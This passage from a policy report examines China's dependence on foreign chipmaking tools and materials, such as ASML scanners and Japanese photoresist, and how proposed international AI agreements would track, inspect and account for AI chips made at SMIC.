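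Output would have to grow more than tenfold in two years to reach that level. In the scenario, HBM production grows about five and a half times, from the 110,000 wafer starts a month that Epoch AI's assumptions imply for CXMT and XMC at the end of 2028 to 600,000 across China at the end of 2030. The remaining factor of about three comes from the design of the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications. Epoch AI assumes the 980 will have four times the computing power of the 960 but only a third more memory, and calls both figures highly uncertain. If the 980 needed as much memory per unit of computing power as the 960, the same HBM supply would support only 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents.

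## Which foreign tools and materials do Chinese chip factories still need?

The Ascend 950 may get all its logic dies and memory from Chinese factories, but those factories run largely on foreign machines. Every advanced chip China makes still depends on ASML's lithography machines, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Chinese toolmakers accounted for about a tenth of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2022. By 2025 their share had reached 35%, according to a Chinese industry association cited by Tom's Hardware. It was more than 40% in etching and in thin-film deposition and 25% in measurement and inspection, but only 18% in lithography. These figures cover all fabs, including those that make older chips, so the share on SMIC's most advanced lines is probably lower. It should rise, because since the end of 2025 fabs adding capacity have had to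 buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese companies.

| Tool or material | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese substitute | Foreign exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Prototype, no chips yet | Blocked since 2019 |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | First machines on trial | Restricted by model and buyer |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | In production use | Advanced tools restricted |
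| Inspection | KLA | In use, 25% of purchases | Advanced tools restricted |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials | Extent of use unclear | US licence needed for SMIC |
| Photoresist for immersion DUV | Japanese companies | Under 1% of the market | Imports continue |
| Servicing and parts | The toolmakers | Independent engineers, second-hand parts | Partly restricted |

### Etching, deposition, inspection and implantation

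SMIC needs many etching and deposition machines because multipatterning repeats both steps. Chinese suppliers are strongest in these two types of machine. Naura, the largest, ranked fifth among the world's chip toolmakers by sales in 2025, and its smaller rival AMEC increased its revenue by more than 30%.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2026 that Beijing was moving Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools onto more advanced production lines, but that Chinese suppliers still lagged in most categories needed for frontier chips. The committee wants tighter controls and sometimes understates Chinese production. For example, it writes that SMIC "has yet to produce advanced logic chips at production volume", although Huawei has sold phones with SMIC's 7 nm-class processors since 2023.

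In a February 2026 journal article, a group of Chinese industry leaders called the country's chip industry "small, fragmented and weak" and counted more than 180 companies working on fab equipment, TrendForce reports. They were arguing for a coordinated national effort, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses.

To raise its yields, SMIC needs inspection machines that find defects and measure whether layers line up. The American company KLA is a leading supplier. The US government put SiCarrier, a toolmaker that came out of Huawei, on the Entity List in December 2024. In March 2025, SiCarrier showed about 30 tools at a trade fair, including some for measurement, etching and deposition. Tools shown at a trade fair may still be far from production use, but SiCarrier reportedly had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan by September 2025.

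Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to set its electrical properties. SMIC bought them from Applied Materials, even after the US government had told Applied to get a licence first. It is unclear how far Chinese implanters have since replaced Applied's machines on advanced production lines.

### The ASML scanners already in China

Advanced fabs use lithography machines called scanners, which expose the wafer with a moving strip of light. Immersion scanners are DUV machines with water under the lens. ASML has 98.7% of the market for them, and Nikon of Japan has the rest. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

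Much of the trade was legal. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, from October 2025, explains that the rules barred particular Chinese companies from buying advanced DUV machines but allowed sales to the rest of the country. One permitted model is ASML's NXT:1980. Patel and colleagues write that it can make 7 nm-class logic, and probably denser chips if the manufacturer accepts slow production and low yields. They add that some SMIC facilities could still receive it. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, describes SMIC as cut off from new immersion scanners. Both accounts could be right if the restrictions depend on what each facility makes.

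Advanced production needs fairly few scanners. If each wafer needs 50 exposures on immersion scanners, and each scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour for 500 hours a month, one scanner would support 1,500 finished wafers a month. ASML's best current model can expose 330 wafers an hour, so these assumptions allow for older machines and a lot of downtime. SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for 2026, 60,000 wafers a month, would take 40 scanners, and the 4,500 wafers a month that Huawei needs for the Ascend 950 would take three.

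These are round numbers, and SMIC's processes may need more exposures. But even if they need twice as many, 80 scanners would cover all of SMIC's advanced capacity. Most of the machines China imported must therefore be making older chips or memory. Their owners could move some to advanced lines or strip them for parts.

### How long would they last without ASML?

There is no reliable public estimate of how long Chinese fabs could keep their scanners running without ASML's support. Scanners need replacement parts, software updates and regular adjustment, and without that support they would probably decline gradually before stopping completely. They would be idle for longer, and successive exposures would line up less well. Multipatterning is particularly sensitive to poor alignment, so yields on advanced chips could fall while the same scanners still worked well enough for older ones.

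The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese fabs were using second-hand parts and independent engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to sustain 7 nm production. A fab with many scanners can also keep its best ones running with parts from the others. However, these fabs have not yet had to operate entirely without ASML's support, so the upgrades are weak evidence of how they would cope after several years without it.

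The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban sales of immersion scanners to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, along with the servicing of machines they already have. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt similar controls, but the Dutch government opposes it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that the bill might slip to 2027, and Chinese fabs can stock up on parts in the meantime.

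### Chinese DUV scanners

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners and planned to produce about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A day later, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Aishengna, a state-owned firm with no website. Aishengna had absorbed engineers from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier.

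Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody has shown a machine in public. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were to receive the first machines in 2026 for trials. The scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning, but its speed and alignment accuracy are unknown. Since September 2025, SMIC has been testing an earlier Yuliangsheng scanner, which the *Financial Times* compared to a model ASML introduced in 2008. There is no public evidence that any Chinese immersion scanner is making chips for sale.

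Some critical parts in the Chinese-made scanners come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers held back production in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*.

A month before the news, the AI Futures Project had forecast that Chinese scanners would enter large-scale commercial use at 7 nm in the mid-2030s. It reached this date in two ways. The global industry needed 27 to 30 years to get from early DUV tools to 7 nm production, and adding that to the dates of SMEE's early milestones gives 2032 to 2038. The project also judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as good as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML and its customers needed another 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nm, and the same pace would give 2033 to 2036.

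The forecast is based almost entirely on one company's history, and the AI Futures Project lists reasons why China might be faster, such as knowing which approaches failed. Five trial machines do not disprove the forecast, because they fall far short of large-scale commercial use. But production well below that scale would matter for an agreement that limits computing power. Five scanners a year are less than 4% of ASML's output of about 130, yet at the rates assumed above they would support 7,500 wafers a month, more than the Ascend 950 needs. The real figure will be lower if the machines are slow or often break down, though the Chinese government may tolerate this, as it may tolerate SMIC's low yields.

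### The Chinese EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early that year. It produced EUV light but had not exposed a wafer. Huawei coordinates the project, which involves more than 3,000 researchers, according to Tom's Hardware. The builders used parts from older ASML machines and relied on former ASML employees. Sources said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without those employees. The government wants chips from the machine by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

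The light source is one of the main obstacles to a Chinese EUV machine. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so the machine makes fewer chips. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 W, while a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 W. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a 15 W source in October 2026, with a claimed 90% Chinese content, and that it is three to five years from mass production. That is a fortieth of ASML's power, and a complete machine also needs mirrors, a wafer stage and control systems of similar quality.

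*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China's announcements of progress may be meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. He recalled that a Chinese DUV machine drew attention a few years ago but, as far as he knew, never reached mass production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* adds that Chinese local governments and companies exaggerate their progress to win recognition and funding from Beijing.

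The AI Futures Project uses the same two methods as for DUV and gets dates between 2037 and 2044 for large-scale EUV production at 5 nm. These dates are compatible with a first working chip around 2030, since ASML took more than a decade to go from its first demonstration machines to commercial production. Chinese AI chips will almost certainly be made with DUV machines for the rest of this decade.

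### Photoresist

China depends on imports even more for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, than for scanners, though photoresist gets much less attention. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). China's resist comes mainly from Japan, and the imports must be continuing because Chinese fabs are still running.

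Resist also deteriorates in storage, typically within about a year, so a fab can't stockpile enough for the next decade as it can with machines. A Japanese ban on resist could therefore stop advanced production sooner than a ban on new scanners, unless Chinese chemical companies supplied a good enough substitute in time.

### How tools and parts reached SMIC

A US enforcement case against Applied Materials shows how equipment got to SMIC after the government restricted sales. In September 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security told the company by letter to get a licence before supplying certain items to SMIC. Applied Materials applied, but while its applications were pending it moved part of its production for SMIC to South Korea. It partly built ion implanters in the United States, sent them to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing, and shipped them from there to China. Between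 November 2020 and July 2022 it made or attempted 56 such shipments, worth about $126 million.

Applied Materials believed that the work done in Korea made the implanters foreign products, outside US jurisdiction. Its test for this relied heavily on the hours of labour done there, according to Fenwick. The bureau rejected this reasoning because the Korean subsidiary had mostly joined American parts to half-built American machines. Under the settlement of February 2026, Applied Materials paid $252.5 million, the legal maximum. It must also complete two audits, and could lose its export privileges if it fails to pay or complete the audits, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). The penalty came more than three and a half years after the last shipment, and none of the reported terms requires anyone to remove the implanters from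 SMIC's fabs.

In a second, far smaller case, Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, paid $1.5 million over 884 items worth about $2.8 million that reached SMIC's Beijing subsidiary in 2021 and 2022. They included flowmeters, pressure sensors and devices that protect machines from dips in voltage. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that all the items belonged to the least restricted category of US exports and needed a licence only because of the buyer. Exyte's Shanghai subsidiary knew the parts were for SMIC but did not realise a transfer within China needed a US licence. Some of the items went through Chinese distributors.

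Applied Materials had a record of every implanter and its destination, so a registry that required suppliers to report sales would have revealed the shipments, whatever the company thought about the machines' origin. The Exyte parts would have been much harder to track because they were cheap, ordinary, and transferred within China. The government learned of those transfers because Exyte itself reported them.

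### Why staggered controls led to stockpiling

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands each control their own toolmakers' exports. The main US restrictions began in October 2022, Japan's in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September 2023. In the months between, a Chinese fab that could no longer buy an American machine could often buy a Japanese or Dutch one, and it had good reason to do so before the later controls began.

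Patel and colleagues describe a recurring pattern. When the United States tightens its export rules, it usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies because their governments have their own controls, but matching controls often come six months later or not at all. Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of equipment, and Japanese suppliers charge extra for fast delivery. Japan and the Netherlands also lack matching rules on re-exports, so a restricted tool can reach China through a third country.

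Chinese companies also stockpiled because they expected new rules. CXMT expected to join the Entity List and bought years' worth of tools in 2024, though it had not been listed by September 2025. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking tools in 2022 but was the world's fourth-largest buyer in 2024. China spent $38 billion on products and services from large foreign toolmakers in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among those toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024.

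China's share of ASML's system sales has since fallen from 41% in 2024 to about 20% in 2026. A drop is expected after a buying rush, although strong demand elsewhere has also reduced the share. China is still buying, and SEMI, the industry's trade association, expects it to remain the largest market for chipmaking equipment through 2028.

### Should an agreement track tools instead of chips?

There are clear advantages to tracking chipmaking tools rather than chips. ASML ships about 130 immersion scanners a year, while Nvidia makes millions of chips. A scanner is a large machine that needs a cleanroom and can work for decades, and the manufacturer knows who first bought it. Counting scanners would also provide some evidence about chips from a Chinese fab that never enter a chip registry. If a company declared 10,000 advanced wafers a month but had 40 scanners on the line, more than that output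 would need, inspectors would have good reason to ask how it was using the rest.

The manufacturer's engineers could also help, because they visit the machines and would notice if one had moved. A servicing ban under the MATCH Act might cause China's scanners to deteriorate, but it would also remove the outsiders best placed to say where the machines are. An agreement could instead offer servicing in return for access.

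The main weakness of tracking scanners is that they set only a very loose limit on AI chip production. If all 180 imported DUV machines were suitable, they could support 270,000 advanced wafers a month at the rates assumed above, 60 times what the Ascend 950 needs. Three missing scanners could be enough to make a million AI chips a year. Scanners are also used to make phone processors and memory, so their location doesn't show what they produce. Upgrades with second-hand parts can also raise a fab's output without any new sale.

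Sales records also show only the first buyer. According to a congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, US officials need permission from Chinese authorities to check where a tool has gone. This can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort the officials on the visit. The committee also reports that Huali, the Hua Hong foundry to which SMIC is said to be licensing its processes, was preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai. Huali's fab was not on the Entity List at the time, so it could buy tools that SMIC's advanced fabs could not.

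To cover machines already installed, an agreement could start with an inventory of every scanner in China, which inspectors would compare with ASML's and Nikon's records. China would have to consent, but inspectors would at least know from the records how many machines to look for. No foreign company has such records for Aishengna's scanners. If Aishengna meets its target of 20 scanners in 2027, the uncounted machines could soon support more AI chip production than Huawei had in 2026. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already too common for foreign sales records to reveal much about a fab's capacity. Photoresist might be a better check for now, because fabs use it up and have to keep importing it, but only until Chinese companies can make their own.

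## What do proposed AI agreements assume about who makes the chips?

Foreign sales records give only a loose upper limit on how many AI chips a Chinese fab can make. To get an actual count, inspectors would need access to the fab under an agreement. Researchers have published detailed designs for such agreements since 2023, and most would track chips from the fab to the data centre. The researchers usually argue that this is practical because so few companies can make advanced chips. That argument is weaker for China than for the rest of the industry, but most of the designs could still cover SMIC if China signed the agreement and admitted inspectors.

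### What the designs would do about production

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system that several later designs draw on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a company's AI chips for traces of a forbidden training run. But a clean sample proves little if the company has chips the inspectors don't know about, so they would also need a directory of every AI chip and its owner. A consortium of governments would start the directory at the fabs, for example by filming the key machines. It would then follow the wafers through cutting and the dies through packaging. If any went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Governments would learn of new fabs by watching the trade in lithography machines.

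*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors might apply methods from nuclear arms control to AI chip production. States would report their AI chips and the machines that make them. Inspectors would check advanced fabs against their declared layouts, watch the gates and monitor purchases. Baker offers this as an illustration of what is possible, not as a policy recommendation.

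Later work ranges from lists of methods to a complete treaty:

- Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods, each with a way to evade it.
- Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, wrote the full paper behind the MIRI summary that argues for tracking chips.
- Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its AI chips.
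- Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance* in 2025.
- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty for MIRI, with an article on chip production.
- Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and outline a system of their own for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit.

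The table shows what each design would do about chip production. The entries for Harack and colleagues, and some of those for Baker and colleagues, are based on Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. A dash means the design's plan for production doesn't include that measure.

| Design | Registry | Chain of custody | Fab inspection | Limits on production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | All AI chips and their owners | Fab to final owner | At every advanced fab | – |
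| Baker | Chips and the machines that make them | Monitored transport | At every advanced fab | – |
| Wasil and colleagues | Chips in declared data centres | – | Yes | – |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips and production sites | Fab to data centre | Yes | – |
| Baker and colleagues | Optional | Some production tracking | – | Possible, but costly |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Some production tracking | Yes | – |
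| Scher and colleagues | Chips in all but the smallest clusters | Fab to data centre | Yes, by methods still to be chosen | Halt where tracking fails, optional cap |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Implied | Fab to data centre | Yes | Halt where tracking fails |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Each party would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or about 31 Ascend 950s. Article VI requires monitoring of logic die and HBM production, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. Where tracking is not feasible, "production of AI chips will be halted" until the coalition's technical body accepts the arrangements. The treaty's Executive Council could also cap yearly production to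 stop any party from building a large chip industry and then leaving.

Under the same article, any transfer of chipmaking equipment "within or between" parties would need a consensus of the Executive Council, on which the United States and China would both sit. Read literally, this would let the United States block Aishengna from selling a scanner to SMIC inside China, and let China block ASML from selling one to Intel in Arizona. The commentary gives a sensible reason for strict equipment rules, which is that a fab can produce chips for many years while a chip lasts only a few. But both governments would probably find such a veto over their own industry hard to accept.

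Baker and colleagues rely on the supply chain much less. They would attach devices to the network cables and power supplies of declared clusters, and would also use interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence. These methods don't depend on who made the chips. A power meter, for example, can be fitted to a cluster of Ascends as well as to one of Nvidia chips. However, inspectors would still have to establish that a state has no undeclared clusters, and Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. A chip registry is optional in their framework, but it would make it easier to rule out undeclared clusters.

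Another of their methods uses security features built into the chips. They name Huawei among the companies that have built or announced one such feature, Confidential Computing, which could let an inspector run agreed tests on a developer's model without seeing the model. They also list untrusted suppliers as a serious weakness of these features. The United States would have to trust a feature that Huawei designed and SMIC manufactured, and China would have to trust one from Nvidia and TSMC.

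The designs contain little about Chinese production. In a footnote, Baker lists SMIC, TSMC, Samsung and Intel as companies that each report fewer than 20 modern fabs. Wasil and colleagues list "local manufacture of chips" as a way to evade customs checks, but name no country or company. Scher and Thiergart write that supply-chain tracking will work only as long as no "alternative chip production pathways" become viable. The draft treaty's commentary on production acknowledges that "China has an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips", but names neither Huawei nor SMIC. Neither company appears in Shavit's section on the supply chain or in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of new chips.

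### Is the supply chain as concentrated as the designs assume?

Koopmanschap and Barten make the fullest argument that AI chip production is concentrated in a few companies. TSMC dominates advanced logic dies and packaging, three companies make the HBM, and only ASML makes EUV machines. They conclude that tracking chips, restricting transfers and controlling fabs would be enough today to keep new chips inside the system, and that the supply chain is "unlikely to disperse in the coming years". Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants.

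This argument makes a claim about how many fabs there are and another about where they are. The number is still small. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen fabs in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nm or below. Even with new lines at SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei's own fabs, an inspectorate could station people at all of them. The location matters more for tracking without China's help, which works only if the fabs are in countries that share their records. Each part of the supply chain now has a Chinese alternative, though all of them are smaller or less advanced:

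- **Logic dies.** SMIC makes Huawei's, so TSMC's records no longer cover every important AI chip.
- **Lithography.** SMIC does not use EUV machines, so ASML's monopoly on them does not prevent Chinese production. SMIC does need DUV machines, but Aishengna has begun making those in China.
- **Memory.** CXMT and XMC supply HBM for some Ascends, but Huawei reportedly plans to use mostly Korean memory in its next flagship.
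- **Packaging.** SJ Semiconductor offers Huawei a smaller alternative to TSMC's packaging.

Some of the proposed checks would therefore miss Chinese chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could judge what a fab can make by looking for EUV machines. By that test alone, SMIC's fabs would seem unable to make advanced AI chips. Wasil and colleagues also suggest estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines, which would work better. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect that tracking parts of the supply chain such as EUV machines could prevent secret chip production for years, but at SMIC, inspectors would have to look at DUV machines instead.

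The draft treaty's commentary says inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and by circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has these circuits but apparently lacks the HBM, and Epoch AI expects it to account for half of Ascends in 2026. An inspector who tracked only HBM would miss it. The commentary recommends monitoring logic dies as well, which would close this gap.

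The concentration argument still holds for the most powerful chips. Nvidia's leading products depend on all of these foreign suppliers, and Huawei's total computing output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's. Koopmanschap and Barten could fairly say they were writing about frontier chips. But for an agreement that limits training, the number of chips that escape it matters, however small their share of the world total. Scher and colleagues make this point when they explain that old chips matter because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

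How much the Chinese chips matter depends on how many operations an agreement allows. According to the draft treaty, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take two years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would allow up to 10²⁷. The table also assumes half of peak speed for the 500,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei may make from Chinese logic and memory in 2026.

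| Unmonitored chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (5,000 H100-equivalents) | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 10% (50,000) | 6 hours | 8 months |
| All (500,000) | 34 minutes | 23 days |

Training on real Ascends would take longer than these estimates, because they are harder to use for training than Nvidia chips. Even if training took ten times as long, 1% of the chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit in less than a month. A state would have to hide a large part of a year's production to exceed a limit of 10²⁷.

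### Tracking from outside and tracking by agreement

Governments can track chips in two ways. Tracking from outside uses the records of foreign suppliers, such as TSMC's deliveries, ASML's sales and customs data, and doesn't need China's cooperation. Tracking by agreement requires China to declare its fabs and open them to inspectors. Wasil and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that a country can use on its own from methods that need the other side's permission.

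| Measure | Who has to cooperate | What it would take for an Ascend made at SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' and customs records | Foreign companies and their governments | Nothing from China, but the records cover only imported machines, materials and parts |
| Registry of chips | Makers, sellers and owners | Reports from Huawei and its customers |
| Chain of custody | Every fab, packaging plant and carrier | Records from SMIC, the memory makers, the packaging firms and Huawei |
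| Fab inspection | The fab and its government | Access to SMIC |
| Production cap | Every government with fabs | China's consent and a reliable count |
| Halt in production | The government that controls the fab | An order from the Chinese government |

Even tracking from outside needs Taiwan's help, because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by their treaty and accept inspections without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

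#### The TSMC dies in the Ascend 910B

Outsiders could have tracked the dies that Sophgo ordered, because TSMC had records of them. Wasil and colleagues propose searching customs data for imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need, and financial data for unusually large purchases. Sophgo's order should have stood out in both. They also warn that buyers can hide behind shell companies. The records of this order named the wrong customer, and nobody checked them in time.

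Outside records would have helped much less once the dies were in China. A foreign official could ask Sophgo what had become of them, but could not search a warehouse or packaging plant without Chinese permission. Under an agreement with Shavit's proposed rule, Sophgo would have been responsible for every die until another registered company accepted it. Inspectors could have compared TSMC's delivery figures with the dies Sophgo still held and the packages it had sold. Huawei could not have used the dies openly without revealing where they came from.

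Dies that Huawei acquired before the agreement began would be harder to deal with, and in 2025 it still had a large stock of them. The draft treaty requires registering chips in clusters and tracking newly produced chips, but old, unpackaged dies do not clearly belong in either category. Since Scher and colleagues would also monitor packaging, inspectors could count the old dies when Huawei sent them to be packaged. That would work only at declared packaging plants, and Shavit notes that the plants that process finished wafers are less concentrated than the fabs. Requiring loose dies and memory stacks to be declared when the agreement begins would be a simple improvement.

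#### An Ascend made at SMIC

No foreign company has a record of the logic dies that SMIC made for Huawei's Ascend chips. Outsiders can only estimate how many there are from inputs such as memory, and those estimates go wrong when the design changes, as Patel and colleagues' 2025 forecast did when Huawei released a chip without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The number of imported lithography scanners is an even poorer guide. Tracking from outside can therefore show that China can make AI chips and roughly which parts are scarce, but not how many chips there are or where they went.

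Under an agreement, inspectors could follow SMIC's dies from the fab to a data centre just as they would follow TSMC's, even if the chips contained no foreign parts. Nothing about SMIC's technology rules out trying this, though the inspectors might not be able to count accurately enough.

SMIC's chips lack one useful check. When TSMC sells dies to a Chinese company, the seller and the buyer keep records under different governments, so if one side lies, its records will not match the other's. SMIC, CXMT, the packaging firms, Huawei and most of Huawei's customers all answer to Beijing, which could arrange for all their records to agree. Inspectors would need their own measurements. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they have not modelled how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the central difficulty here.

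The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a partial solution. Baker describes its one new monitoring method, a procurement channel that required Iran to report a wide range of nuclear-related imports and get UN Security Council approval for them. A similar channel for scanners, spare parts and photoresist would give inspectors foreign figures to compare with SMIC's own. It would combine the two kinds of tracking but become less useful as Chinese suppliers replaced the imports.

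### Would China open its fabs?

Supporters of these designs answer that if China joins the agreement, inspectors can visit SMIC's fabs like any others, because they are on the territory of a party. Shavit's consortium would monitor each country's new fabs, and the draft treaty covers every plant that makes or might make AI chips. Both designs assume that China would agree. Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide.

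Arms control history partly supports this assumption. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections, including permanent monitoring at factory gates. Scher and colleagues point out, however, that inspectors at those gates could weigh and scan vehicles but could not enter the factory. Fab inspectors would probably need to go inside, because a truckload of phone processors looks much like a truckload of AI chips.

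China would also have a reason, which Taiwan does not share, to keep American inspectors out. SMIC's fabs contain equipment that reached them in breach of US export controls, such as the ion implanters from Applied Materials. An inspector who counted the machines would learn which foreign tools SMIC depends on most, and the United States could use that knowledge to tighten its controls. An agreement would therefore probably have to settle the dispute over export controls or use inspectors from other countries.

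In return, the draft treaty would give sales of AI chips between parties a presumption of approval, so Chinese companies could again buy Nvidia's best chips for monitored data centres. That would make Huawei's chips less necessary, though China might keep making its own in case the United States left the treaty. A cap on production would be harder to negotiate. The treaty says that a cap should allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but not how countries would share it. If each country's share followed its present production, Huawei would stay far behind Nvidia while the treaty lasted.

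### Could an agreement halt production at SMIC?

If tracking is impossible at a fab, the draft treaty would require that fab to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt the same rule and argue that a halt is feasible because the world has only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers. The small number would make a halt easier to organise but would not give anyone the power to impose one. The Chinese government could order SMIC to stop, but other governments could only cut off parts, servicing and materials, and SMIC might continue for a long time with what it had.

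A halt would also be difficult to verify because SMIC makes phone processors as well as AI chips. To confirm that the fab had stopped making Ascends but was still making phone processors, inspectors would need to see what was on the wafers. If China's refusal to grant that access was the reason for the halt, they could not check. Scher and colleagues accept that even a complete ban on new AI chips would require some monitoring to make sure that fabs had closed or were making only other chips.

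Without access to a fab, inspectors could confirm only a complete shutdown, for example from its power use and deliveries. A shutdown would deprive China of most of its advanced phone processors as well as its AI chips, and a government willing to accept that loss would probably find it easier to let the inspectors in. The threat of a shutdown could therefore help persuade a country that has joined the agreement to cooperate, but it would not constrain a country that stayed outside. For countries outside the agreement, the draft treaty relies on export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort on action to disrupt dangerous AI projects.

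## Could inspectors account for every chip a declared Chinese factory makes?

If China joined an agreement, declared its advanced fabs and admitted inspectors, the inspectors would have to check that every AI chip from those fabs goes to a registered data centre. They could use a material balance, which compares what enters a factory with what leaves it, what stays in stock and what becomes scrap. Scrap makes this difficult for chips, because SMIC probably throws away at least as many large dies as it sells, and a faulty die looks just like a working one.

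### The account, stage by stage

Inspectors would start by recording how many blank wafers enter production. A few wafers break or fail, and the rest are finished some months later. A test machine then presses fine probes onto each die and records whether it works. After sawing, the working dies go to a packaging plant and the faulty ones become scrap. The packaging plant joins the logic dies to their memory, tests the packages, scraps the failures and ships the rest. A server maker then installs the packages in a data centre.

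At each stage the numbers have to add up:

- wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + increase in wafers still in production
- dies on finished wafers = working dies + scrapped dies
- working dies = dies put into packages + increase in stock
- packages begun = packages shipped + packages scrapped + increase in stock

The table gives an illustrative calculation, not a published estimate. It assumes a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, about twice what the Ascend 950 seems to need in 2026. Each wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², 35% of the dies work, and each package contains two dies. One package in five fails. For simplicity, the calculation also assumes that no wafers break and stocks stay constant.

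| Stage | Count in a year | How chips could leave the account |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 120,000 | The fab runs extra wafers without recording them |
| Wafers finished | 120,000 | The fab reports good wafers as broken |
| Dies tested | 17.2 million | Someone removes dies before the test |
| Dies scrapped | 11.2 million | The fab reports working dies as faulty |
| Packages begun | 3.0 million | Some dies go to an undeclared packaging plant |
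| Sets of memory used | 3.0 million | The memory maker supplies extra sets |
| Packages shipped | 2.4 million | The plant reports good packages as failed |
| Packages installed | 2.4 million | The buyer moves packages to another site |

The count is most sensitive to the reported yield of the logic dies. If the fab understates that yield by one percentage point, about 172,000 working dies a year go unrecorded. With enough memory, they could make 86,000 packages with the computing capacity of roughly 43,000 H100s, or about 35,000 H100s after packaging losses. Falsely reporting 1% of wafers as broken, or 1% of packages as failed, would hide only about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

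That many chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations within hours, but would need about nine months to reach 10²⁷. An error of one percentage point is therefore serious under a strict agreement but may be tolerable under a loose one.

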